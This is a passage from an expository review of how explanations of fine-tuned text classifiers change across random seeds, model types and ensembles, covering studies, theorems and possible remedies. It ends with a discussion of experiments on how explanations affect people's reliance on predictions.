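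| Method | Headlines, BERT | Headlines, RoBERTa | Average of 16 pairs | Trained and untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 65% | 52% | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 53% | 66% | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 46% | 35% | 56% | 50% |
| KernelSHAP | 57% | 55% | 65% | 29% |

All these figures are far above the 14% expected by chance. But with integrated gradients on RoBERTa, two models shared only about half of their top tokens. In a typical 22-word headline, that means about three of the six highlighted tokens would change after retraining.

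Gradient saliency looks most stable across seeds, but judging by the untrained-model test in the last column, its stability probably comes more from the encoder that both models started from than from what they learned about the task. KernelSHAP's 65% is more informative because it is far above the figure for an untrained model.

KernelSHAP's figure may also overstate the effect of the seed, because the method's own random sampling adds variation. Zafar and colleagues used about 2,100 altered texts per headline. Yang and colleagues used a similar number, 2,000, and their repeated runs on a single model still often disagreed. Separating the two sources of variation would require running KernelSHAP twice on each model and comparing the overlap between runs on the same model with the overlap between different models. SmoothGrad needs the same check, but gradient saliency and integrated gradients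 don't, because they involve no random sampling.

Two features of the study matter when applying its results to another classifier. Zafar and colleagues fine-tuned at most the last two layers of each encoder, whereas many developers fine-tune every layer. They also report how often the paired models agreed, but not the second model's accuracy. For BERT on headlines, the models agreed 88% of the time, so their accuracy could differ by up to 12 points, though such a large gap is unlikely with identical training.

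### One hundred French classifiers

Bogaert and colleagues had many more models but explained only two short news texts, of 49 and 51 tokens. They applied a version of layer-wise relevance propagation to each of the 100 equivalent models. To measure agreement on a text, they split its 100 explanations into two groups of 50, joined the scores in each group end to end, and calculated the Pearson correlation between the two lists, so that each model's explanation was compared with that of one other model. They repeated the split 10,000 times.

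| Models | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| The 100 closest in accuracy | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| The 100 most accurate | 0.15 | 0.42 |

Selecting the models by accuracy made almost no difference, so differences in accuracy do not explain the disagreement. The confidence intervals are fairly narrow (for example, 0.04 to 0.21 for the first text with the 100 closest models), but they only describe uncertainty about the choice of models. Two texts are too few to tell whether 0.13 or 0.42 is more typical, or whether both are unusual.

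Their illustrations show that the changes can alter what a reader would conclude. All the models correctly classified an article about a parliamentary motion as news. With seeds 1 and 2, the explanations emphasised punctuation, conjunctions and quotation marks, which suggests that the classifier recognises a style of writing. With seed 3, the emphasis on the political parties, the government and the European Union suggests that it recognises a subject. An editor checking whether the classifier confused news with politics would get opposite impressions from equally accurate models.

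For comparison, the researchers built a logistic regression, a much simpler model, from 19 features of each article, such as its proportion of adjectives and its punctuation. Its training has a single solution, so every run produces the same explanation. However, its accuracy was about 8 percentage points below the best CamemBERT result on the RTBF articles (88.9% against 96.6%) and about 14 points below on articles from the newspaper *Le Soir* (76.8% against 90.5%).

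Measuring seed sensitivity takes little compute for a classifier of this size. One pass through the training articles took four minutes on a single graphics processor, and each model needed two passes, so training all 200 took about 27 hours. A bank could repeat the measurement with its own classifier over a weekend.

### Correlation with the mean explanation

Comparing each explanation with the average of the others gives a higher correlation than comparing explanations in pairs. Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert recommend this measure in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, partly because it needs fewer calculations when there are many models. They leave some explanations out, average the rest and correlate each omitted explanation with that average, so no explanation is compared with an average that includes it. They also considered a signal-to-noise ratio, which divides the variation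 between words in the average explanation by the variation between models for each word. They rejected it as the main measure because it can stay the same when models disagree about which of two words matters more.

The average of many explanations keeps what they have in common, while the peculiarities of individual models largely cancel out. If every pair of explanations has correlation *ρ* and all vary by the same amount, the correlation of one explanation with the average of *M* others is

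*r* = *ρ* / √[ (1 + (*M* − 1)*ρ*) / *M* ]

For large *M*, this is close to √*ρ*, which is always higher than *ρ* unless agreement is perfect or absent. With 99 other explanations, the two measures correspond as follows:

| Correlation between pairs | Correlation with the mean |
|---|---|
| 0.13 | 0.35 |
| 0.42 | 0.64 |
| 0.49 | 0.70 |
| 0.80 | 0.89 |

A result of 0.70 can thus mean that any two models agree only moderately. For a lender that replaces one model with a retrained copy, the correlation between pairs of models is the relevant figure, because the applicant sees one model's explanation, not the average of 100. The correlation with the mean is more useful for comparing tasks or explanation methods measured in the same way.

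### Sentences with one decisive word, and with none

Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, used the correlation with the mean to find which texts have unstable explanations. For each task, they fine-tuned 200 models, selected 100 equivalent ones and applied relevance propagation to texts that all 100 gave the same label.

Their first dataset consisted of 10,000 ten-word English sentences. Every sentence in one class contained the name "John", and every sentence in the other contained "James" instead. RoBERTa learned to separate the classes perfectly. Across 80 test sentences, the explanations were almost identical from seed to seed and gave high scores only to the name, so the method also passed a planted-word test. When the researchers shuffled the sentences' words before training, the explanations became slightly but significantly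 less stable for nearly all the test sentences. They suspect that the models learn small, irrelevant relations between words and that these also appear in the explanations.

They then replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" identified the second class. The task remained perfectly learnable. Explanations stayed stable for sentences with "John", but for those without it, their correlation with the mean explanation fell to about 0.7, equivalent to roughly 0.5 between pairs of explanations. Attributions can score only words that are present, but the model classified these sentences by the absence of "John". The scores spread across the sentence instead, averaging somewhat higher at its beginning and end and next to the replaced word.

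A hospital classifier could easily label a discharge note low-risk because it mentions no complications. If a display shades a few words in that note, the clinician will think those words lowered the risk, but the display may well shade different words after the model is retrained with a different random seed.

In their third experiment, Loncour and colleagues compared two real tasks and found that explanations were more stable for abstracts in astrophysics and number theory than for French news and opinion articles. Stability also differed between the news and opinion articles. The researchers suggest that scientific vocabulary separates the two subjects more clearly. But the abstracts were also in English, less than half as long, and classified by RoBERTa instead of CamemBERT, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of vocabulary from these other differences.

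### Studies that found more agreement

In 2021, Wu and Ong concluded that random initialisation has only a limited effect on explanations. They fine-tuned BERT twice on each of four sets of reviews and tweets and compared four attribution methods. The correlations between the two models' attribution scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.91 on short texts and from 0.73 to 0.86 on long ones. For relevance propagation alone, they ranged from 0.79 to 0.89, far above the 0.13 to 0.42 for CamemBERT.

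In their paper on metrics, Bogaert and colleagues criticize Wu and Ong for using only two seeds and not checking that the models were equally accurate or gave the same labels. These criticisms are fair, but they don't explain the high correlations, because comparing models that differ in accuracy, or explanations of different labels, would be more likely to reduce agreement than to increase it.

The way Wu and Ong combined the texts is a more promising explanation. They do not say whether they calculated a correlation within each text or pooled the scores from all of them, and pooling can produce a high correlation even when the explanations conflict. Suppose one model scores the three words of a text 1, 2 and 3, and another scores them 3, 2 and 1. In a second text, the first model's scores are 11, 12 and 13, and the second's are 13, 12 and 11. The correlation is −1 within each text but 0.95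 across all six words, because both models score every word in the second text higher. Gradients can differ between texts in this way because they shrink throughout a text when the model is very confident.

Real differences in method and data probably contribute too. The two groups used different rules for relevance propagation. Reviews also contain words such as "disturbing" or "hilarious" that nearly any sentiment model will use, whereas news articles rarely contain a word that is enough to identify them as news.

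Ferrando and colleagues varied the pretraining seed. They took ten BERT models from MultiBERTs, a collection pretrained from different random weights, fine-tuned each on single sentences from film reviews, and compared the explanations for all 45 pairs of models. Their own method, ALTI, scores each token in a layer by how close its contribution is to the layer's output vector, then multiplies these scores through the layers as attention rollout does. ALTI gave more consistent explanations than gradient methods on both top-quarter Jaccard similarity and rank correlation.

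ALTI may be more stable partly because it ignores the classification network on top of the encoder, so differences that arise there don't affect its scores. This also means its scores are the same whichever label the user wants explained. ALTI still did well on a removal test, with a comprehensiveness of 0.32 for BERT on these sentences against 0.22 for integrated gradients, so it isn't stable merely because it ignores the model. The experiment is most relevant to a firm choosing between separately pretrained encoders. A firm that retrains its classifier from the same downloaded encoder each time faces only the variation from fine-tuning.

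Attention scores appear to vary little between fine-tuning runs. In *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), five runs on the same film-review sentences left 14.5% of neighbouring token pairs unstable, meaning that the more important token changed in over 10% of comparisons. Training for three passes instead of one gave the same figure. Adding random noise to the model's weights raised it to 88%. The paper treats the noisy models as representative of the full Rashomon set (all models nearly as accurate as the best one), but adding noise does not ensure that a model stays that accurate. The paper calls the evidence preliminary, and the small number of token pairs justifies that caution.

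### What makes an explanation sensitive to the seed

Redundant evidence is the most plausible general cause, and Zafar and colleagues suggest it for their own results. Imagine two simple classifiers that add up points for good news:

| Headline contains | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| "rises" only | 3 | 1 |
| "beating" only | 1 | 3 |
| Both words | 4 | 4 |

The models give the Varno headline, which contains both words, exactly the same score for opposite reasons. If most of the training headlines also contained both words, training would barely favor either model, and the seed could determine which one resulted. *The Attribution Impossibility* claims more generally that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete. A ranking faithful to each model must put "rises" first for A and "beating" first for B. To be stable as well, it would have to leave the two words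 tied, so it would not be a complete ordering.

Weak or missing markers have a similar effect, because many words can then receive small scores that are easy to reorder. Examples are the sentences without "John" and the random strings of tokens used by Kamp and colleagues. For the random strings, the positions that the explanations favoured differed only slightly between seeds, but the differences were significantly larger than random explanations would produce in every combination of encoder, method and dataset. The strings contained no evidence, but each model had developed its own slight bias towards certain positions.

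The stability of explanations seems to depend more on markers than on the difficulty of the task. The classifier that had to notice a missing "John" was always right, yet half of its explanations were unstable. Loncour's master's thesis, *Explainability and machine learning (for text)* (2025), also concludes from real classification tasks that difficulty and stability are unrelated. A highly accurate model may therefore highlight different words after retraining.

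The evidence on text length is mixed. Wu and Ong found lower correlations for longer reviews, and Loncour's thesis reports an effect of length in artificial texts. A long text has more room for redundant evidence. But Zafar and colleagues' results, averaged over all encoders and methods, do not follow this pattern:

| Dataset | Average words per text | Texts in the dataset | Top-quarter overlap between seeds |
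|---|---|---|---|
| Financial headlines | 22 | 4,846 | 59% |
| Film-review sentences | 19 | 9,613 | 62% |
| Full film reviews | 227 | 50,000 | 65% |
| Biographies | 61 | 397,907 | 71% |

Overlap rises with the amount of data instead. Apicella and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Poiret and colleagues that also found more consistent explanations with more training data. This is plausible because a larger dataset contains more headlines with "rises" but not "beating", which favor one set of weights over others. The four datasets are weak evidence for it, though, because they differ in many other ways. A developer could test it directly by training on a quarter, a half and all of the same examples.

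The stability of explanations across seeds also depends on how much of the network changes in training. In their paper on metrics, Bogaert and colleagues compared fully fine-tuned CamemBERT models with models whose encoder they froze, training only the small network on top. The frozen models' explanations were clearly more stable. Across 100 frozen models, only ten different words appeared among the seven highest-scoring words for a short text, whereas most of the text's 51 words appeared across the fine-tuned models. Zafar and colleagues also found more stable explanations with smaller encoders. The average overlap was 74% for DistilBERT compared with 63% for BERT, and 66% for DistilRoBERTa compared with 54% for RoBERTa. A bank that wants steadier explanations could try a frozen or smaller encoder first and check how much accuracy it loses.

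It is less clear which random element of training changes explanations the most. Apicella and colleagues varied the initial weights, the order of the data and dropout separately, training 100 models for each. On tabular data, changing the initial weights generally produced the least agreement about which features were most important, while on images the three differed less. The size of the Rashomon set, the group of models that perform about equally well, did not predict how much their explanations would disagree. None of the networks was a pretrained encoder. When a pretrained encoder is fine-tuned, only the small network added to it starts from random weights, so the order of the examples could matter relatively more. Fixing those starting weights and changing only the order would show how much the order matters for a given classifier.

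## Do differing explanations from equivalent models undermine trust?

In one hypothetical case, a lender's classifier processes an applicant's written account of her business and outputs "refuse", and the explanation highlights "seasonal". A copy trained with a different random seed also outputs "refuse", but its explanation highlights "recently founded". In a second hypothetical case, a hospital's classifier flags a discharge note as high-risk, and the explanation highlights "lives alone". A retrained copy flags the same note, but its explanation highlights "missed appointments". The two copies in each case are equally accurate, and removal tests support all four explanations.

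When equivalent models give different explanations, one common argument for trusting none of the explanations relies on a principle that does not apply to retrained models.

### The argument from implementation invariance

Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan proposed implementation invariance in 2017, in the paper that introduced integrated gradients. It requires functionally equivalent models to receive identical attributions. Applied to retrained classifiers, the argument goes as follows:

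1. A sound explanation method gives equivalent models identical attributions.
2. Two copies of a classifier that differ only in their random seed are equivalent.
3. The method gives the two copies different attributions.
4. The method is therefore unsound, and nobody should act on its explanations.

The first premise is reasonable for anyone who wants to know how a model's output depends on its input. If two models always give the same output for the same input, either both outputs depend on "seasonal" or neither does. The premise is less reasonable for an engineer who wants to know how a model reaches its output, since two models can compute the same function in different ways.

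The first premise requires functional equivalence, and the second is false in that sense because retrained encoders are almost never functionally equivalent. Even the models in Zafar and colleagues' closely matched pairs gave some texts different labels.

Like gradients, exact Shapley values and occlusion with a fixed mask token depend only on the model's outputs, so they satisfy the first premise automatically. If one of these methods scores two retrained models differently, the models are different functions, so the different scores may be correct. Different scores from KernelSHAP or layer-wise relevance propagation are weaker evidence that the models differ, because those scores can also differ for other reasons.

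A weaker principle would be that nearly equivalent models should receive nearly equal attributions. If two models' probabilities differ by at most δ on every text used to compute the scores, their occlusion scores for a word differ by at most 2δ, because each score is the difference between two probabilities. The same limit holds for exact Shapley values, which average such differences. But some of these texts have words missing, and models that agree on complete texts may still disagree on these. Suppose two models both give "Varno profit rises" a probability of 0.94, but without "rises" one gives 0.86 and the other 0.50. The word's occlusion score is 0.08 for one model and 0.44 for the other, and both scores are correct.

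### Identical labels with different gradients

Two classifiers can give every possible input the same label and still have unrelated gradients at nearly all of them. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) prove this in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* for classifiers with two labels, where the label depends on whether a score *h*(*x*) is above or below zero. For any bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable function *g*, even one unrelated to *h*, there is another classifier that gives every input the same label as the original but whose score has the same gradient as *g* everywhere except in an arbitrarily thin strip around the decision boundary.

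The proof builds the new classifier by adding a constant to *g* where the label is positive and subtracting one where it is negative. This leaves the gradient unchanged except in the strip where the two parts join.

An example with two inputs shows how this works. Suppose a lender rates each account from −1 to 1 for profitability, *u*, and for neatness of writing, *v*, and approves the loan when *u* is above zero:

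| Model | Score when *u* > 0 | Score when *u* < 0 | Gradient away from the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | *u* | *u* | 1 for *u*, 0 for *v* |
| New | *v* + 2 | *v* − 2 | 0 for *u*, 1 for *v* |

The labels always match, because *v* is never large enough to change the sign of the new score. Yet gradient saliency highlights profitability in the original model and neatness in the new one. This doesn't violate implementation invariance, since the two models assign the same labels but different scores.

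Larger changes to the input give a different result. For an account with *u* = 0.8 and *v* = 0.5, changing *u* to −0.8 lowers the original score by 1.6 and the new score by 4.0. Changing *v* to −0.5 instead leaves the original score unchanged and lowers the new score by 1.0. By this measure, profitability matters most in both models. The theorem is therefore a stronger reason for caution about gradients at a single point than about methods that compare quite different inputs.

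If two models assign the same label to every possible text, the same edits will change the label in both. An applicant who asks what she would have to change would get the same answer from either model, however much their gradients differed. Retrained models don't label every text identically in practice, but a lender can check whether the edits an applicant might make have the same effect in each model.

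Black and colleagues also report that, on the German Credit dataset, individual networks with similar accuracy shared on average fewer than two of their five most important features.

### What the disagreement means for each claim

The lender used the original model, not the retrained copy, to refuse the applicant's loan. If "seasonal" drove that model's output, this remains true however many other models the lender could have trained. One objection to the explanations in the two opening cases is that they depend on the random seed, so they are arbitrary and nobody should act on them. The lender had no reason to prefer one seed to another, and so no reason to tell the applicant "seasonal" instead of "recently founded". But withholding the explanation would leave her knowing less about the decision she received.

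The objection is stronger if a clinician takes "lives alone" as a discovery about what puts patients at risk. Another equally accurate model relied more on the phrase about missing appointments, so the highlight is weak evidence that living alone matters more. But the two explanations conflict only if someone treats each phrase as the whole reason, since both circumstances could put the patient at risk.

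For an auditor, an explanation only has to be accurate for the deployed model. *The Attribution Impossibility* describes an audit in which an applicant's postcode, a possible proxy for race, ranks as the third most important feature, and eighth after the model is retrained. The paper concludes that the audit's result depends on the seed and not on how much the model relies on the protected attribute, but the retrained model may really rely less on the postcode. If the lender used the first model, the auditor should report what that model did.

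An explanation that is accurate for the deployed model is not enough for an applicant who resubmits her application after the lender has replaced the classifier, because fixing the problem that led the old model to reject her may not change the new model's decision. A clinician also cannot learn from such an explanation whether living alone is a good reason to treat a particular patient differently.

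The most defensible position is that the importance of the disagreement depends on the claim:

| Claim | Effect of a different explanation from a second model |
|---|---|
| These words drove this model's output. | None, if tests on the deployed model support the claim |
| Changing them would change the output. | None until the second model replaces the first, when the change needs a new test |
| They are good reasons in the case at hand. | Small, because financial or medical evidence has to settle the matter |
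| Another equally good model would give the same reasons. | The claim is false for this text |

The problem is more serious when the two models disagree about the label itself. Whether the applicant is refused then depends on the random seed, and no explanation can make that decision less arbitrary. A lender that retrains its classifier to check the explanations should therefore compare the labels first.

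### The impossibility theorem

*The Attribution Impossibility*, a May 2026 preprint by three independent researchers, presents the conflict between models as a theorem. It concerns tables of data in which each column has one importance score for the whole model, such as its average absolute SHAP value over all the rows. It defines three properties of a ranking of columns:

- The ranking is faithful to a model if it places column *j* above column *k* whenever the model gives *j* the higher score.
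- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
- It is complete if it places one column above the other in every pair.

The theorem assumes that, for any two columns in a correlated group, some model scores the first higher and another scores the second higher. The preprint calls this the Rashomon property.

Suppose one model scores income above debt ratio, and another does the opposite. A complete ranking must place one feature above the other, say income. If the ranking is also stable, it must place income first for both models. But a ranking faithful to the second model must place debt ratio first, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful to both models.

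The argument depends almost entirely on the assumption that the models disagree, which correlation between columns gives reason to expect but doesn't guarantee. If swapping two columns would leave the statistical pattern of the data unchanged, then swapping their roles in a model gives an equally accurate model with the two scores exchanged, but real columns are rarely so alike. In data on 32,581 loans from Lending Club, the borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but neither this pair nor any other correlated pair had an unstable order, because one column in each was clearly more important. Correlation alone is therefore not enough to make models disagree, although the preprint's title and abstract suggest that it is.

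The researchers concede in an appendix that it is "trivially impossible" for a fixed ranking to match conflicting models. They verified the theorem with Lean, a program that checks proofs, but this can't show that the definitions suit a particular use. Some of the experiments also need clarification. For a correlation of 0.9 and a difference of 0.2 between the columns' true effects, models disagree about the order 48% of the time in one table and never in another.

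The proposed solution is to give up completeness and report income and debt ratio as tied. But under the preprint's definition, a tie is unfaithful to both models, because a faithful ranking for either model must put one column strictly above the other. Faithfulness and stability therefore contradict each other even without completeness, provided that two columns can't each rank above the other. The solution works only under a weaker definition, in which a faithful ranking may leave the order open but must never put the lower-scoring column on top. The preprint uses this weaker definition when it measures unfaithfulness, since it doesn't count a tie as an error.

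### From table columns to words in one text

The short proof applies equally to two models that rank "rises" and "beating" in opposite orders. Many such reversals have appeared in experiments with retrained encoders, so the theorem adds little to those results.

The preprint's argument that reversals are inevitable doesn't apply to fine-tuning a pretrained encoder. The argument requires a training procedure that treats the two features alike, and the preprint lists built-in preferences for certain features as an exception. Fine-tuning falls under that exception because the encoder already has different vectors for "rises" and "beating" before fine-tuning starts. So there is no reason to expect two related words to swap places in half of all retrained models, as the preprint predicts for perfectly interchangeable columns.

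The preprint also argues that explanations of individual cases are at least as unstable, on average, as global rankings, because averaging over many cases reduces the variation between models. This assumes that averaging leaves the gap between two features unchanged. Suppose income scores 0.30 and debt ratio 0.10 for half of a lender's applicants, and the reverse for the other half. Both features then average 0.20, so a tiny change in the model can reverse their global ranking, even though each applicant's own ranking is quite stable. Likewise, the explanation of a text with one decisive word can be stable even if the global rankings are not.

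In the preprint's experiments with text, explanations of single posts were much less stable than the global ranking of words. The researchers trained 50 tree-based models on posts to internet newsgroups, using word counts as features. The most important word was unstable in 60% of the posts, but only two pairs of words had a global order that changed in more than 10% of comparisons. Unlike an encoder, however, these models treat each word as a table column. The researchers also ran a small test of attention scores in DistilBERT, but they explicitly do not claim that the theorem formally extends to it.

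### Changing the type of model

A lender may also have to choose between types of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared four tree-based models with logistic regression on 24 datasets, using only the test cases for which all five models predicted the same outcome (68.3% on average). In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation between two SHAP explanations was below 0.5. The correlation averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and logistic regression.

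Thackshanaramana concludes that the type of model is the main cause of disagreement, but the experiments don't fully support this. The explanations of the tree-based models came from an exact method, and those of logistic regression from KernelSHAP with 1,000 samples, so part of the disagreement may come from the explanation methods. In another experiment, the explanations of XGBoost models trained with different seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000, which Thackshanaramana takes as proof that chance in training causes none of the disagreement. According to *The Attribution Impossibility*, however, the seed has no effect on XGBoost unless it trains on random samples of rows or columns, so the models in that experiment may have been identical.

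The results for neural networks are more relevant to encoders, although none of the networks was a pretrained encoder. Explanations from two neural networks had an average correlation of 0.55, only slightly above the 0.51 for a neural network and a tree-based or linear model. For networks like these, changing the type of model seems to add little to the disagreement already found between two neural networks. A bank that replaces BERT with RoBERTa should compare their explanations even if every predicted label stays the same.

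### Averaging the explanations

If single models give conflicting explanations, one remedy is to train several and average the results. The method in *The Attribution Impossibility*, called DASH, averages each column's absolute SHAP values over about 25 models. Two averages are almost never exactly equal, so the user needs a test to decide when to report a tie. The test divides the average difference between two scores by its standard error:

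*Z* = |average difference| / (*s* / √*M*)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the difference across *M* models. A value below 1.96 counts as a tie. The same test works for words, as in this invented example with the original headline classifier and four retrained copies:

| Model | "rises" | "beating" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Copy 1 | 0.25 | 0.36 | −0.11 |
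| Copy 2 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Copy 3 | 0.24 | 0.32 | −0.08 |
| Copy 4 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| **Average** | **0.31** | **0.29** | **0.02** |

Here *s* is 0.11 and *Z* is 0.4, so the words count as tied. But a low *Z* can also mean too few models to detect a real difference. The preprint estimates that getting the order right 95% of the time takes at least 2.71 × *s*² / (average difference)² models, or 83 in this example. A display that shows a tie after five models should describe the order as uncertain, not the words as equally important.

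In the preprint's simulation of loan decisions, 43.2% of 6,602 refused applicants would have received a different main reason depending on which of 25 models the lender consulted. When the scores were averaged across models, every applicant's main reason was stable. But a single average can give each applicant only one main reason, so this result is informative only if it compares averages from separate groups of models.

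A more serious objection is that an average may not describe any model. Suppose that ten copies of the lender's classifier give "seasonal" a score of 0.4 and "recently founded" a score of 0, and another ten do the reverse. Both averages are 0.2, although no copy relied on both terms. *The Attribution Impossibility* counts it as an advantage that DASH leaves the deployed model unchanged, and suggests telling refused applicants that income and debt ratio were jointly the main risk factors. If the deployed model relied almost entirely on income, that statement would be false. The average describes what the training procedure tends to produce. That may interest a supervisor, but the applicant wants to know why she was refused.

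### Deploying the whole ensemble

The objection disappears if the lender also makes its decisions with the ensemble, by averaging the models' probabilities. For occlusion, the ensemble's score for word *i* is

*A*ᵢ(ensemble) = (1/*M*) Σₘ [ *f*ₘ(*x*) − *f*ₘ(*x* without *i*) ] = (1/*M*) Σₘ *A*ᵢ(*f*ₘ)

Averaging the explanations then gives exactly the explanation of the average model. The same holds for exact Shapley values, gradients and integrated gradients, as long as they keep their signs. It doesn't hold for the absolute values that DASH averages, for the lengths of gradient vectors, or for an ensemble that decides by majority vote.

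In *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023) tested how many models such an ensemble needs. They trained 1,000 small neural networks on each of five financial datasets, changing only the starting weights, and compared the explanations of separate ensembles. Their strictest measure was the probability that two ensembles had the same top five features for a person, with the same signs. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the median probability rose from 50% for single models to 95% for ensembles of 20. On a home-equity loan dataset, it rose from zero to about 40% with ensembles of 12.

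They also tried to get more variety from fewer trained networks by adding small random changes to the weights and by sampling new networks along paths between trained ones. Using both techniques, they reached about 40% on the home-equity data with only two trained networks. On some datasets, explanations still rarely matched. On credit-card data with 90 features, two ensembles of four networks had matching SmoothGrad explanations for 4% of people, or 11% with both techniques. Larger random changes could also make explanations agree more while reducing accuracy, so developers using this method have to monitor both.

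The experiment did not include encoders, but a simple calculation gives an idea of what they would need. If the explanations of any two models have correlation *ρ* and all vary by the same amount, the correlation between two separate ensembles of *M* models is

*Mρ* / [ 1 + (*M* − 1)*ρ* ]

For the lowest and highest correlations between Bogaert and colleagues' single models, 0.13 and 0.42, ensembles would give:

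| Models in each ensemble | Starting from 0.13 | Starting from 0.42 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 50 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

Reaching 0.9 would take 61 models for the less stable text and 13 for the other. Each label and explanation would require that many times as much computation. Sharing one frozen encoder among the models would remove nearly all of the extra computation, because only the small networks on top would need to run separately, but it would probably reduce accuracy somewhat.

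### Abstaining when the models disagree

Black and colleagues propose ensembles in which each model votes for a label. The ensemble abstains if a statistical test finds that the most popular label's lead could be due to chance. The user sets an upper limit, α, on the probability that the ensemble returns a label other than the one the training procedure most often produces. With ten models and α at 5%, at least nine must agree for it to return a label.

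On seven datasets, ensembles of ten models never gave conflicting labels and usually abstained on 1% to 5% of inputs. For a lender, abstaining would mean sending the application to a loan officer. If seven of the ten models output "refuse" and three output "approve", she would know that the training procedure doesn't determine the decision.

The guarantee covers only the label, so all ten models could refuse the applicant and still highlight different words. Black and colleagues found that ensembling without abstention doubled, on average, the agreement between explanations on their main measures, but they did not prove any limit on the remaining disagreement.

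### Reporting what the models share

Another remedy is to report only the comparisons on which all the models agree. Gabriel Laberge and colleagues proposed such consensus rankings in 2023. In the occlusion scores for the Varno headline, the original model and the first retrained copy disagree about the order of "rises" and "beating", and about that of "Varno" and "12%". They agree on everything else:

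"rises" and "beating" > "profit" > "forecasts" > "Varno" and "12%"

If the deployed model is one of those compared, every comparison in this ranking is true of it, which an average can't guarantee. The ranking is less informative than the model's own, and adding models can only remove comparisons. With 100 models, a few unusual ones could leave almost nothing to report. Requiring only 95% of the models to agree would keep more comparisons, but some might be false for the deployed model.

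A lender or hospital could also show how much the explanations vary. The display for the discharge note might report that "lives alone" was among the top three phrases in 30 of 100 models and "missed appointments" in 90. A clinician would learn that the second phrase is the more dependable signal in these training records. She would still not know whether it is medically important, because all 100 models learned from the same records and could share a mistake. The display should also mark which phrases the deployed model relied on, since these may be less common ones.

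Thackshanaramana summarizes this variation as a reliability score, the average rank correlation between all pairs of explanations for a case. When the score from four models was above 0.7, a fifth model's explanation agreed with theirs 89.2% of the time, compared with 34.1% when the score was below 0.5. This suggests a practical rule for withholding unstable explanations, but the 0.7 and 0.5 cutoffs come from tabular data and carry no statistical guarantee, so an encoder's developer would have to set new ones.

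### Choosing a model for its explanations

When many models are equally accurate, a developer can choose the one with the most convenient explanations. If only 5% of retrained models give an explanation that omits an embarrassing word, the chance of finding at least one such model is 64% after 20 training runs and 99.4% after 100. The developer could then present that model's explanation without mentioning the other runs.

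The choice of model type offers similar freedom. Thackshanaramana examined 200 people in census data for whom XGBoost and logistic regression predicted the same income group. The two models' top three features differed for 99.5% of them. Logistic regression consistently emphasised education, sex and age, while XGBoost emphasised marital status, relationship and occupation. A company that wanted to avoid questions about sex discrimination might prefer XGBoost's explanations. But the relationship column includes "husband" and "wife", so a model can use information about sex without giving the sex column a high score.

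The theorem about gradients implies that, in principle, a developer could make nearly all of a classifier's gradients point to acceptable features without changing any of the labels it assigns. The theorem doesn't provide a practical way to do this with an encoder. Training 100 ordinary models and selecting one is much easier, and an auditor who sees only the chosen model can't tell that the developer did this.

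Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, see the same variety as an advantage. Their Rashomon sets typically contain models within 1 to 3 percentage points of the best model's accuracy. If someone finds inputs on which the deployed model fails, or an attack that fools it, its owner can switch to another model in the set without retraining. The set also remains useful after small changes in the data. They argue that regulators should examine the whole set of good models, because developers already produce many of them while searching for the best one.

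If a removal test shows that a lender's classifier depends on an applicant's postcode, switching to an equally accurate model that doesn't is an improvement. The lender should substitute other postcodes to confirm that the new model's output doesn't change, rather than choose the model with the cleanest highlights. To guard against selective presentation, an auditor can require the developer to fix the seed in advance or record every model it trains. She can also retrain the classifier herself to see whether the chosen model's explanations are unusual.

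However, Hsu and colleagues found that each additional model shared gives an attacker more information about the training data, and that more varied sets of models reveal more. Their evidence comes from decision trees, linear models and small neural networks, so the size of the risk for encoders is unknown. A hospital that trained its classifier on patients' notes should still be more cautious about giving an outside auditor 100 models than one, and could let her run the tests on the hospital's computers instead.

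## Do explanations help people make better decisions?

Suppose the headline classifier labels "Varno debt rises 12%, beating forecasts" as "positive", and the explanation highlights "rises" and "beating". Removal tests confirm that these words drove the output, and explanations of retrained copies of the classifier highlight the same two. The explanation is faithful and stable, but the label is wrong. An investor who notices that "debt" isn't highlighted can work out what went wrong and override the label, but one in a hurry may see two encouraging words highlighted and accept the label more readily than without an explanation. Only experiments with people can show which reaction is more common.

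### What a study has to compare

To isolate the effect of an explanation, an experiment needs to compare people who work alone, people who see only the model's prediction, and people who see the prediction with an explanation. Without the prediction-only group, readers could credit the explanation with an improvement that came from the prediction. The experiment also needs separate results for correct and incorrect predictions, because an explanation can make people less likely to reject correct predictions (under-reliance) but more likely to accept wrong ones (over-reliance).

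In this invented example, people judge whether each of 100 headlines is good or bad news, and the classifier is right about 80 of them:

| | Person alone | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers when the classifier is right (80) | 60 | 68 | 75 |
| Correct answers when the classifier is wrong (20) | 14 | 11 | 7 |
| Overall accuracy | 74% | 79% | 82% |
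| Wrong predictions accepted | – | 9 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

The explanation raises the person's overall accuracy by three points, which makes her more accurate than the classifier alone. But she also accepts 65% of the classifier's wrong predictions, up from 45% without the explanation.

Whether this is an improvement depends on the cost of each kind of error. The explanation prevents seven wrongful rejections and causes four wrongful acceptances, so it does more harm than good if accepting a wrong prediction costs more than 7/4, or 1.75, times as much as rejecting a right one. It also depends on how accurate the classifier is. If the explanation adds *g* to a person's accuracy when the classifier is right and subtracts *l* when it is wrong, the overall change for a classifier of accuracy *a* is

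change = *a* × *g* − (1 − *a*) × *l*

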